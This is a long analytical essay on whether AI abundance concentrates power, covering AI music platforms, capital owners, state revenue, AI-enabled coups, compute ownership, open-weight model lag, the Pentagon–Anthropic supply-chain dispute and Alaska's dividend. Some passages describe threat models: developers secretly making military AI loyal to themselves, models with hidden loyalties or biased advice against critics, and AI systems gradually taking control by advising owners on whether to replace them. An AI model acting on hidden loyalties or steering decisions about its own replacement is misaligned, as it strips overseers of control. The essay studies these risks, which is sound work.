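A good harvest therefore gave the North Korean government a chance to regain control over who ate. It tried, but it could not reliably supply the rations, and people soon went back to the markets. With machines that produced unlimited grain, it might have succeeded. Having a second source of food was worth more to North Koreans politically than an increase in the state's grain stocks.

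### More songs than anyone can hear

Recorded music is already abundant. Copying a song costs almost nothing, and AI can now make a new one in seconds. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the French streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by October 2026, more than half of all uploads on peak days. But these tracks made up only 1% to 3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, typically from bots that play songs to collect royalties. At that fraud rate, non-fraudulent streams of AI music would make up only 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

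AI music's low share of streams is weak evidence that people reject it. Deezer keeps fully AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations, playlists and charts, which is a more likely reason for the low share than how the songs sound. In a survey for Deezer, 97% of people failed to tell AI-generated songs from a human one in a blind test.

Other evidence suggests that people listen to AI-generated music when they come across it. The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter* reports that, of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their library. Yet 74% of surveyed streaming users believed they had none. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, said that people replay such songs like any others but feel much less attached to the artists behind them. This weaker attachment fits Imas's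 experiments with art prints and may give well-known musicians some protection.

When music is abundant, power over it lies mostly with the companies that decide which songs people come across. Deezer has removed more than 42 million AI-generated tracks from its recommendations without giving their makers a say. Engadget's *Deezer will let listeners completely filter out AI music* (2026) notes that YouTube Music and Spotify now label AI music too. Spotify also says it can determine whether a profile represents a real person, according to Fortune's *Spotify asks creators to label songs when they're AI generated* (2026). Many musicians may welcome these policies, but platforms can use the same power to hide music made by people.

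Platforms also control how the money is divided. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that Spotify, Apple Music and several others pay artists according to their share of total streams. If a platform shares out $100 million and AI tracks get 3% of the streams, their makers get $3 million and everyone else divides $97 million. Deezer refuses to pay for streams it identifies as fraudulent, but Lanternier thinks AI music that people really listen to should earn royalties.

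AI can produce endless new songs, but record companies have kept some power because they hold the copyright in existing recordings, such as the Beatles'. Universal, Sony and Warner own the rights to most of the best-known recordings, and a streaming service without them would lose many customers. In 2024 all three sued Suno and Udio, whose AI systems generate songs, for copying their recordings. By the end of 2025 Universal had settled with Udio, and Warner with both companies, in deals that included licences for future services.

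Listeners depend on these companies much less than musicians do. Most services offer nearly the same catalogue for a similar price, so a listener can switch quickly. A musician whom Spotify leaves out of its recommendations can move to Deezer too, but most of the audience will stay on Spotify. Some musicians can earn a living from concerts instead, where seats are still limited. Candelon and colleagues report that a record 159 million people attended shows by the concert company Live Nation in 2025. But these musicians may then depend on whoever owns the venues.

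## Does the advantage pass to whoever controls AI production?

A concert company can turn away any one musician, but it can't fill its seats without musicians. Most power-holders similarly need workers, taxpayers or soldiers. Labour-replacing AI, meaning AI and robots that do nearly all paid work better or more cheaply than people, could end these needs.

Even if goods were abundant, people might depend on whoever controls AI production, meaning whoever can decide who may build and run capable AI. That control can come from owning chips, data centres, energy or models, or from making the laws that govern them. Since late 2024, several writers have argued that power would pass to these controllers however abundant goods became. They disagree about which of the old needs matters most, and so about what could prevent this shift in power.

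### Owners without workers

Rudolf Laine, who writes about AI and society, argued in December 2024 that AI would increase the advantage of people who own capital. Money alone often achieves little, he wrote, because difficult work requires unusually able people, who are rare, hard for non-experts to recognise and often committed to projects of their own. The Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop, built a working aeroplane before the much better funded Samuel Langley. AI that did the same work would have none of these drawbacks. Once one copy proved good at a job, anyone who could pay for the computing could run a thousand more.

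Laine concluded that money would buy results more easily than ever, while people without it would lose their usual ways of gaining influence. Existing fortunes might also keep their relative sizes permanently, because everyone would get equally good investment advice from AI. If fortunes of $10 million and $10,000 both grow a thousandfold, the first is still a thousand times larger. Laine expected society to be comfortable even for poorer people, but he feared that no outsider could ever change it.

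This kind of inequality doesn't by itself amount to domination. A billionaire who lives off his own robots has no workers to order about, and he has power over a farmer only if the farmer needs something he controls. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explains how such a need could arise. A firm that dismisses its staff and rebuilds its operations around a leading AI model may be unable to go back. Suppose the firm earns 100 a year with the model, before paying for it, and could earn 60 with its old staff (the numbers are invented). While the firm still has that staff, the provider can charge at most 40. Once the staff have gone, the firm might earn only 20 without the model, so the provider can charge up to 80.

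The provider could also demand obedience. Carvalho expects that leading AI companies will be able to punish firms and even countries by denying them access, much as a union can call a national strike. If a provider tampered with a victim's AI agents, the victim might find it hard to prove.

Carvalho adds that people may stop acquiring the skills they would need without AI. In 2023 a Google DeepMind program went from coding about as well as the median contestant in programming competitions to beating 85% of them. A student who learns of this progress has less reason to learn to code, so the next program will face weaker competition. He fears that this could lead to a general collapse of human skill. That is speculative, but a much smaller loss would trap the firm in the example, since it can't go back to hiring accountants if nobody has trained in accounting.

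Carvalho also imagines, as a worst case rather than a forecast, owners who leave the market altogether. A rich family of the future could convert its car factory to make robots that grow its food and keep its house. It would hire nobody and sell nothing, so the government would have few transactions to tax. A feudal lord lived among the stewards, clerks and blacksmiths who ran his estate, and he owed them something in return. Carvalho thinks a family with no such workers might see no reason to support everyone else, or even for everyone else to exist.

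But withdrawal alone need not make anyone poorer. If the family and its robots disappeared, other people could go on farming and trading with one another. They would suffer only if the family also took land, energy or other things they need. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may get richer while their share of wealth and influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even the necessities of life, for instance because automated businesses outbid them for land and energy. The owners' indifference is far more dangerous if those resources are for sale and most people have no income to bid with.

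### Governments without taxpayers

In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called a similar problem with governments the "intelligence curse". They argued that states invest in people largely because they bring in revenue. Educated workers pay more tax, so schools pay for themselves. Schools would no longer do so if AI companies paid most of the tax. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have less reason to pay for them. Drago and Laine compared AI income to oil income, which has tended to protect dictators who control it.

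A change in who funds a government also changes whose threats matter. Suppose a government raises 100 a year, of which 80 comes from taxes on workers and what they buy. A general strike could cost it most of its income. If three AI companies instead pay 30 each, a general strike costs it at most 10, while one company moving abroad costs it 30. The government now depends mainly on the companies rather than on its citizens. Carvalho expects the companies to use this position to influence government spending.

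Oil income affects countries differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head, but Oman cut child deaths by more than 90% in four decades, while Equatorial Guinea built few state institutions beyond its security services. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog think rulers choose between these courses based on the threats they see to their own survival. If they are right, AI that protected rulers from revolt would remove a reason to provide for their people, as well as the need to tax them.

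The comparison with oil is also imperfect because an oilfield keeps much of its value even if its owner does nothing to improve it, while an AI company that stops improving its models may lose its customers to a rival. But this competition does little to help people who have lost their jobs, since a company that must spend everything on keeping up has even less to spare for them.

Ordinary people could lose influence without anyone intending it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served people partly because they needed them to function. A company replaces its staff with AI to cut costs, and a ministry automates an office to clear a backlog. Those that hold back tend to lose to those that don't. People would still vote and shop, but their choices would have less and less influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, having the state tax AI and share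 the proceeds, would only shift the burden onto politics just as the state comes to need its citizens less.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while hospitals, building sites and armies still relied on people, those people could still bargain. This is a good reason not to treat complete disempowerment as certain, but clerks whose work had already gone would still have lost their bargaining power.

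### Commanders without soldiers

In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow. Members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, which thousands of people had gathered to defend, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove the protection that such refusals give, because a leader with enough AI systems would need hardly anyone's help. In its overview *Extreme power concentration*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours warns that armed forces might adopt systems that obey one person instead of the law. A developer might also secretly make the systems it supplies loyal to itself, or an attacker might break into them. 80,000 Hours also notes that mature democracies have almost never had coups and that armies will probably want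 to test such weapons carefully, but it worries that rivalry with other countries could rush them.

Laine was unsure whether AI would make coups easier overall. Software control could let one person take command of an army, but it would also stop a discontented colonel from marching on the capital. Preventing such coups would protect a country's rulers but wouldn't make the public any safer from them.

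Watching a population has also required many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 staff and well over 100,000 informants in a country of some 16 million. AI could do much of that work. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest and that these purchases helped suppress later protests. This is evidence that AI helps officials control people, but China still employs a very large police force, so there is not yet evidence here that AI can replace those officials.

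The need for soldiers and police is probably the most important need that AI might end. A government that could do without its citizens' taxes would still have to fear an uprising if its soldiers and police might join it.

### Gellner's way out, with machines as producers

Gellner thought rivalry between states had protected producers, because rulers who robbed them or drove them abroad ended up weaker. He did not write about AI, so applying this argument to machines is an inference.

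A state that mistreats its merchants weakens itself, because they can hide their money, work less or move abroad. Robot factories can't do any of this, and they produce as much for a tyrant as for a parliament. If machines are the producers, a state no longer weakens itself by treating people badly. It might even gain by spending less on its people, which is why Laine worried that humane states would have to compete with less scrupulous ones.

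How much a state would gain by spending less on its people depends on whether that spending has to grow with the economy. Suppose that two states each produce 100 a year with machines, and that each unit they reinvest adds 0.3 to the next year's output. The first spends 30% of its output on its people and the second spends 5%, and both reinvest the rest. Their economies grow by 21% and 28.5% a year, so after 30 years the first produces about a sixth as much as the second. If the first instead spends a fixed 30 a year and the second a fixed 5, the first's output never falls much more than a quarter below the second's.

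Abundance makes the second case more plausible, since a fixed amount could keep everyone comfortable while the economy grew. Generosity might therefore put a state at only a slight disadvantage to its rivals, though a quarter could still decide a war. Rivalry gave rulers in Gellner's Europe a reason to treat producers well, but in both of these examples the state gains nothing from its generosity, so something else has to keep it generous.

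Gellner's exit also needed free inquiry to keep technology improving. If AI did the research, states would also need fewer people free to inquire. A state with a single AI monopoly might still fall behind, since the people running it could suppress inventions that threatened them, as agrarian rulers had. Rivalry between states could then favor those that let many AI companies compete. That would protect the freedom of the companies' owners, a much smaller group than Gellner's nations of shopkeepers.

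Even the owners of AI production might lose it to the state. A data centre is large, expensive and fixed in a known place, so a government can seize it about as easily as it once seized a granary. An AI model running on a household's own computer is harder to find, just as potatoes left in the ground were harder to find than stored grain.

The bribery fund used the proceeds of growth to buy the consent of people who could otherwise strike, rebel or leave. AI could make the fund enormous while removing the need to buy their consent.

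### When a small share is enough

Many people find this too gloomy, because sharing would cost the owners so little. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) forecasts that AI will bring a century of technological progress in under a decade, possibly with enough wealth to give everybody a life that today's billionaires would envy. Laine himself calculated that this might take very little generosity. If American billionaires' wealth doubled 16 times, a rise of about 65,000-fold, and they gave only 1% of it to people abroad, that 1% would come to roughly $500,000 for every person on Earth.

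Scott Alexander replied to Laine on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with eight reasons to doubt that a frozen hierarchy would follow. One is that people might have so much that little would be left to buy except prestige goods, such as very old objects. He doesn't think inequality in those would do much harm. 80,000 Hours is not convinced by such hopes, but adds that rulers who felt completely secure would have less reason to be brutal, since autocrats repress people partly out of fear.

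This reply works only if at least some owners keep giving and the things people need also get cheaper. Both seem quite likely if growth is anywhere near that fast. The other side answers that people would then depend on owners who, like the kind master, can change their minds.

What the owners give therefore matters as much as the amount they give. Giving a family a field and a robot it can repair might cost an owner no more than monthly deliveries of food, but he would lose his power over the family, provided the law stopped him from taking back the field and the robot.

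### Voters and courts

Alexander thinks it fairly likely that governments would step in. Voters put up with great fortunes today partly because they think capitalism produces growth. They might be less patient with owners who had become immortal and no longer did anything useful. A wealth tax could then shrink the largest fortunes' share of the economy without confiscating them. If the economy grows by 10% a year and a fortune by only 5% after tax, the fortune's share halves in about 15 years.

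This depends on elections still deciding who commands the machines. Alexander suggests that governments could insist that AI systems obey them over the companies that built them. He thinks a polite letter from the White House might be enough while the companies still need its goodwill.

80,000 Hours replies that AI could change things so fast that elections come too late to matter, and that lobbying and misinformation could distort them. Laine relies on the historian Walter Scheidel, who found that large falls in inequality came from mass warfare, revolution, state collapse and plague, and hardly ever from peaceful reform. By Laine's figures, only about 13% of the world's people live in liberal democracies.

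Scheidel's evidence is less decisive than it looks, because voters in the past had to worry that heavy taxes would discourage people from working and investing. That worry would weaken if machines did the work. But voters are likely to have more influence before labour-replacing AI arrives than after it, because governments still need them. Rules about AI would therefore have to come early, as Norway's institutions came before its oil. They would also have to bind officials as well as companies, because a machine that always obeys the government over its maker does not protect people from the government.

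### More than one owner

Power might also stay divided because no group becomes strong enough to overthrow the state. Alexander imagines this happening if several big AI companies reach a stalemate, or if many smaller institutions run open models. Carvalho takes this possibility seriously. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a model apparently developed at low cost, he thought it much more likely that advanced AI would be cheap to develop anywhere. Customers could then switch suppliers, so threats to deny them access would lose most of their force.

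Competition would weaken the power of AI model owners only if their models were close substitutes and the owners competed in earnest. Carvalho thinks power might then move to companies that build popular applications on top of cheap models, much as Google and Amazon profited more from the internet than the makers of its equipment did. A government could also ban the strongest open models on national security grounds, which would protect the leading companies from competition.

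A deeper problem is that competition among AI companies does not make work valuable again. Carvalho points out that his argument about owners who no longer need workers holds whether the industry has three companies or three thousand. Competition protects people who can pay, but someone with no wage, savings or land could not buy from any seller. Competition is therefore a good answer to the danger of denied access, but people would also need an income or property that no single power-holder could take away.

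Alexander playfully suggests that the very rich might compete for subjects who are free to leave. There are about 3,000 billionaires and 400 billion stars in the galaxy, so each billionaire might rule a planet and offer good conditions to attract people. He admits that this is science fiction. The suggestion assumes that rulers want subjects, but a ruler who needs no workers might want them only for company or prestige.

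### AI on everyone's side

Ordinary people would have AI too. A tenant's assistant could check a lease or prepare an appeal, and millions of assistants could help their users agree on common demands. Emerson listed coalitions as one way weaker parties can gain power, and AI could make them much easier to form. 80,000 Hours mentions that commercial competition could keep giving everyone access to better models, and that AI could make direct democracy more practical. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building tools for negotiation and collective decisions before they are urgently needed.

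However, such an assistant helps only if it serves its user, and the user may be unable to tell whether it does. 80,000 Hours worries that AI advisers could subtly favour the companies that made them, whether or not anyone intended it. Rich opponents can also buy more computing power. If a tenant's assistant does the equivalent of ten hours' work on a case and the landlord's systems do 10,000, the two sides are unequal even if they use the same model.

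Having their own AI protects people better against someone who withholds goods than against someone who attacks them. A family that wants to grow food and repair its machines needs AI good enough for those jobs, and it makes little difference if a company has far better AI. But the gap becomes dangerous if the company wants the family's land.

An AI assistant can't create bargaining power for people whose work nobody needs. It could organise a strike of ten million of them in an afternoon, but nobody would lose anything when they stopped working.

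### Systems that refuse orders

Soldiers have sometimes refused terrible orders, but have often obeyed them. AI trained to follow the law might do better, since it would have no pension or family that anyone could threaten. 80,000 Hours lists such training among the promising ways to prevent power grabs, along with audits that look for hidden loyalties. Automation threatens to remove the check that soldiers' refusal places on commanders, but it would strengthen that check if the training worked.

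An example shows how much would depend on the training. Suppose a plotter needs 100 officers, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing and exposing the plot. The chance that they all go along is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Then suppose 100 copies of one AI system replace them. The copies will probably all make the same decision, so if the system has a 5% chance of refusing, the plot has a 95% chance of going ahead. But if good training raises the chance of refusal to 99.9%, the plot has a 0.1% chance, which is lower than with the officers. Real officers influence one another, so they are a weaker safeguard than this calculation suggests.

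Whoever can retrain the system can undo all this. Alexander notes that companies and governments always have an interest in telling an AI to follow them. Outsiders would need some way to check what the system had learned and whether anyone had changed it since. Using systems from several unconnected developers would also help, because a single hidden instruction could no longer control them all.

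A system that can refuse its owner for good reasons can also refuse for bad ones, and Alexander thinks people might want an off switch in case it tries something crazy. But the person holding the switch may be the one the system ought to refuse. Requiring a court and a legislature to agree before anyone uses the switch would be safer, and at least a few people would still have jobs in which their refusal counted.

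### Which controller?

"Whoever controls AI production" could mean several different parties, and they would not all gain the same kind of power.

A chip maker can refuse to sell new chips, but the chips it has already sold normally keep working. Its power is therefore mainly over who can expand, and a refusal to sell takes months or years to have its full effect. Customers can use that time to look for another supplier, though building a rival chip factory may take even longer.

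A data-centre owner can cut off a customer in seconds, but a customer who can run the same model elsewhere may be back at work fairly soon if another provider has spare machines. The owner also depends on a steady supply of electricity and the goodwill of the host government.

AI developers shape what a model does as well as who may use it. A developer could make its system give worse advice to a rival or a critic, who might never notice. But a trained model is a collection of numbers, which Carvalho thinks would be fairly easy to steal. Once a model is stolen or published, its developer can no longer decide who uses it. Those with enough computing power to run it gain, so the advantage may move to the data-centre owners.

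States can overrule all these companies within their own borders, since they make the law and command the police. Voters and courts have the best chance of keeping control through the state, but only for people who can vote there. Carvalho warns that if advanced AI stays expensive, other democracies could come to depend on the United States for their economies as well as their defence. Their citizens have no say in American elections. He also expects the government and the leading companies to merge into an "AI complex", as he calls it, with public money, special exemptions and shared security. Citizens could then no longer turn to the state for help against a company, or hope that a company would resist the state.

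Finally, control could pass to the AI systems themselves. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without any revolt, as people hand over one decision after another to systems that decide better than they do. The systems' owner seems secure as long as they need his electricity and permission and he can replace them. But the systems might also come to run the power stations, write the contracts and advise him on whether to replace them. If he had long ago dismissed everyone who could check that advice, he would depend on the systems as completely as other people once depended on him, even though he still owned everything on paper.

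## How concentrated is control of AI production now, and what would spread it?

No owner has yet lost that much control to their own machines. At the end of 2026, people still decide who may build and run the most capable AI, and most of those people work for a small number of companies. The number varies by part of the business. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, but many more can run a good model, and anyone with $20 a month can use one of the best models.

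### From chip factory to data centre

Control is most concentrated at the start of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to make nearly all the leading AI chips, including those for Nvidia and Google.

Chip design is a little less concentrated. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that by mid-2026 Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the world's capacity for running AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Google's newest chips supplied about 14%, according to the same estimates, which were reported in the Russian news article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Blackwell's share of raw computing power was only 50%. The 73% figure comes from a theoretical index, and in a test with one open-weight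 model, Nvidia's GB300 chip reached about half the predicted speed.

Ownership of AI computing power has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data miss some owners. But the total was also growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, it grew about eightfold between the two dates, so the computing power owned by everyone else grew about sixfold even though their share fell from 37% to 29%.

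Whether this counts as spreading depends on what people need the computers for. A hospital that wants to run a model just needs enough computing power to run it, while a company or state that wants to build a better model than Google's has to consider how much it has compared with Google.

The gap between countries is wide too. China had only three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres operating or under construction in July 2026, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five American companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, against $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance together.

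Spending on that scale keeps nearly everyone else out of the top of the industry. But it is also a sign of competition, because companies that had agreed to keep computing power scarce would build less of it. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, an essay from the spring of 2026, counts only five companies that have been able to afford to build a leading model. It argues that three of them gained little from the spending, which left OpenAI and Anthropic in the lead. That judgement may have been too harsh, since in November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* placed Google and Meta, as well as OpenAI, ahead of every Chinese developer.

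### How far behind are the rest?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the main reason to think control could spread. In 2023 they were far behind closed models. On a combined score by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Llama 2 got 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo got 75.7. By the end of 2024, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V3 had almost caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 against 95.5.

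Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. He counts from the first day a publicly available closed model matched the open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November, but the gap grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model.

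Other measurements are less encouraging. *How far behind are open models?* finds that, across 17 benchmarks, open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the private results are probably closer to the lag users would notice. Epoch AI puts the average lag at three months on its own index. All these comparisons leave out models that the leading companies have built but not released.

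Chinese companies also owe part of their progress to the companies ahead of them. They can train on the answers of American models, which is called distillation, and copy methods that others have already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could do neither. Tom's Hardware reports that the American government has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, that Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation, and that the lag could grow to nine months.

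Nine months hardly matters to a clinic that wants help reading scans, but it could matter a great deal to an army, or to a company trying to automate AI research before its rivals do.

### Better methods and more chips

Recent gains in what AI models can do have come mainly from better algorithms, according to Jared Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Owning the most chips may therefore not be enough to stay ahead. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations.

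Dozens of governments and hundreds of companies could afford a training run of 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so the run would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost some $140 million at $2 an hour. Liang's figures imply that the world's AI chips are equivalent to about 44 million H100s, which could finish the run in under two hours if they could all work on it together.

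Most of those governments and companies don't know how to use the operations well. Some of that knowledge is about reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. They were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of ability.

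Such knowledge spreads quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models that took different tests on a single scale, which lets researchers compare their ability with the computing power used to train them. On that basis, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3 × 10^24 in two years, which might cost $4 million.

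More efficient methods help followers do what the leader could do two years ago, but they don't help them overtake the leader. Suppose a leader has 100 units of computing power and a follower has 10. If both become six times more efficient, they have the equivalent of 600 and 60, and the leader is still ten times ahead. If the leader finds the better method and keeps it secret, the gap widens to 600 against 10.

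Finding better methods also takes chips, because researchers have to test their ideas. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for how the two combine:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

A company with ten times as much computing power but the same staff makes progress 10^0.45, or about 2.8, times as fast. But if AI does the research, the labour also runs on chips, so ten times the chips could provide ten times the labour and ten times the experiments, making progress ten times as fast. The exponents are only a modelling assumption, but the reasoning suggests that automating research would make chips more valuable to own, even while each model needed fewer of them.

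Researchers disagree about how far this has already happened. The evaluation group METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have increased its research computing power to keep its faster researchers supplied, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. It expects their share to rise within a few years. Until then, a newcomer with money and good ideas can rent the computing power it needs.

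### What $20 a month buys

The price of using AI has fallen much faster than its ownership has spread. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites an estimate that better software alone cuts the cost of running a model of fixed ability about threefold a year, and cheaper hardware cuts it further. At that rate, software alone would bring the cost of a $90 job down to $10 in two years. The essay attributes most of the software savings to companies training small models to imitate large ones.

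When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, its researcher Noam Brown pointed out that for $20 a month people could use a model that surpasses the best humans in some domains. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, which quotes him, also reports that most early users disliked how the model behaved because, though brilliant at hard problems, it was bad at working out what they had asked for. These users could complain or switch to a rival, but only OpenAI could retrain the model.

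An OpenAI subscriber pays the price of a meal to use AI that required an enormous investment. But OpenAI decides what the model will refuse to do, what it will cost next year and whether the subscriber may keep an account. It can also use a stronger model itself before selling it. Cheap electricity likewise made households far better off without giving them any control over how power stations were run.

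As with the ten wells, though, a subscriber whom OpenAI turns away loses little if a rival sells a model that is nearly as good for about the same price.

### Companies that need one another

The companies that control AI production also depend on one another. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, which makes Google a supplier to one of its main competitors. Even Nvidia depends on its largest four or five customers for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI. Google needs Nvidia less because it has developed its own chips, but it still needs TSMC to make them.

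In Emerson's terms, each company's power over the others is partly offset by its dependence on them, so none could easily seize control of the rest. But this mutual dependence does little for people outside the chain. Google's need for TSMC gives Google's customers no power over Google. All these companies also need permits, electricity and courts, which a government can withhold.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

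In 2026 the American government and Anthropic fought openly over who decides what an AI model may do. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes how the dispute began. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading developer to put its models on classified government networks. The Pentagon demanded the right to use its model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

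On February 27 President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the classified networks the same night. In March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days and forbade contractors to use them in defence work.

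Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. On August 27 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

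The law at issue in San Francisco concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, while the one at issue in Washington covers any person who might "manipulate" a product. The majority in Washington held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her view that Congress had foreign saboteurs in mind, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

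By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government's version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. On November 18 the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 the full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases. The court had not announced a decision by early December, so the designation was still in force.

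The government did not want to rely on a supplier that could build refusals into its product, a complaint any customer of an AI company could make. Unlike most customers, the government could punish the supplier. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though the government seized none of its computers. But the government never got Anthropic to drop the two limits. It could only buy elsewhere, which was possible because several companies sell similar models.

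When AI companies compete, a small firm that is cut off by one supplier can turn to another. But so can a government whose supplier refuses, on ethical grounds, to help it watch the population.

The government still has a good case. Nobody elected Anthropic, and Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, welcomed the ruling because no private company would now insert its opinions into the chain of command. Most people would not want a weapons maker to decide which wars its customers may fight. But the limits in dispute would have protected citizens from their own government. If every remaining supplier accepts all lawful uses, that protection depends on what the law forbids and whether courts enforce it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling could reach other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government says it needs.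 A company that wanted to sell the army a system trained to refuse some orders would now have to consider that risk.

### Who can stop the payments?

Even if control of AI production stays concentrated, other people could share in the income from it. Proposals for sharing that income differ widely in how much they would pay. They also differ in who could take the money away again, which matters more for domination.

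Donations are easier to stop than other ways of spreading wealth. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The sums could be enormous, but only the founders' consciences hold them to the pledge, and they choose who benefits.

Cash payments from a government are more secure, because voters can punish politicians who cut them. Jason Stockwood, Britain's investment minister, said in January 2026 that people whose industries AI wiped out might need some sort of basic income along with retraining, though this was not government policy. The main drawback is the expense. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 265 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, nearly half of what the federal government spent in 2025. A legislature that passes such a payment can also repeal it, and under the intelligence curse recipients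 would have little besides their votes to defend it.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska shows how secure a popular payment is in practice. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties, mostly from oil, into a Permanent Fund. The fund is now worth more than $80 billion, and since 1982 nearly every resident has received a yearly dividend from its earnings, ranging from $331 in 1984 to $3,284 in 2022. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found that the dividend did not reduce employment overall, although more people worked part-time.

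Alaska's constitution protects the Permanent Fund's principal but does not provide for a dividend. After oil prices fell in 2014, the state, which has no income tax, ran short of money. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, which cut each payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. One serving legislator and two former ones sued. The state supreme court ruled in 2017 that the dividend must compete for annual funding like any other programme.

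In a 1999 advisory vote, about five in six Alaskans opposed spending the fund's earnings on government. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore the old dividend formula, but legislators would not pay for it. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one in 1982 but worth less than a third as much after inflation. The old formula would have given about $3,800.

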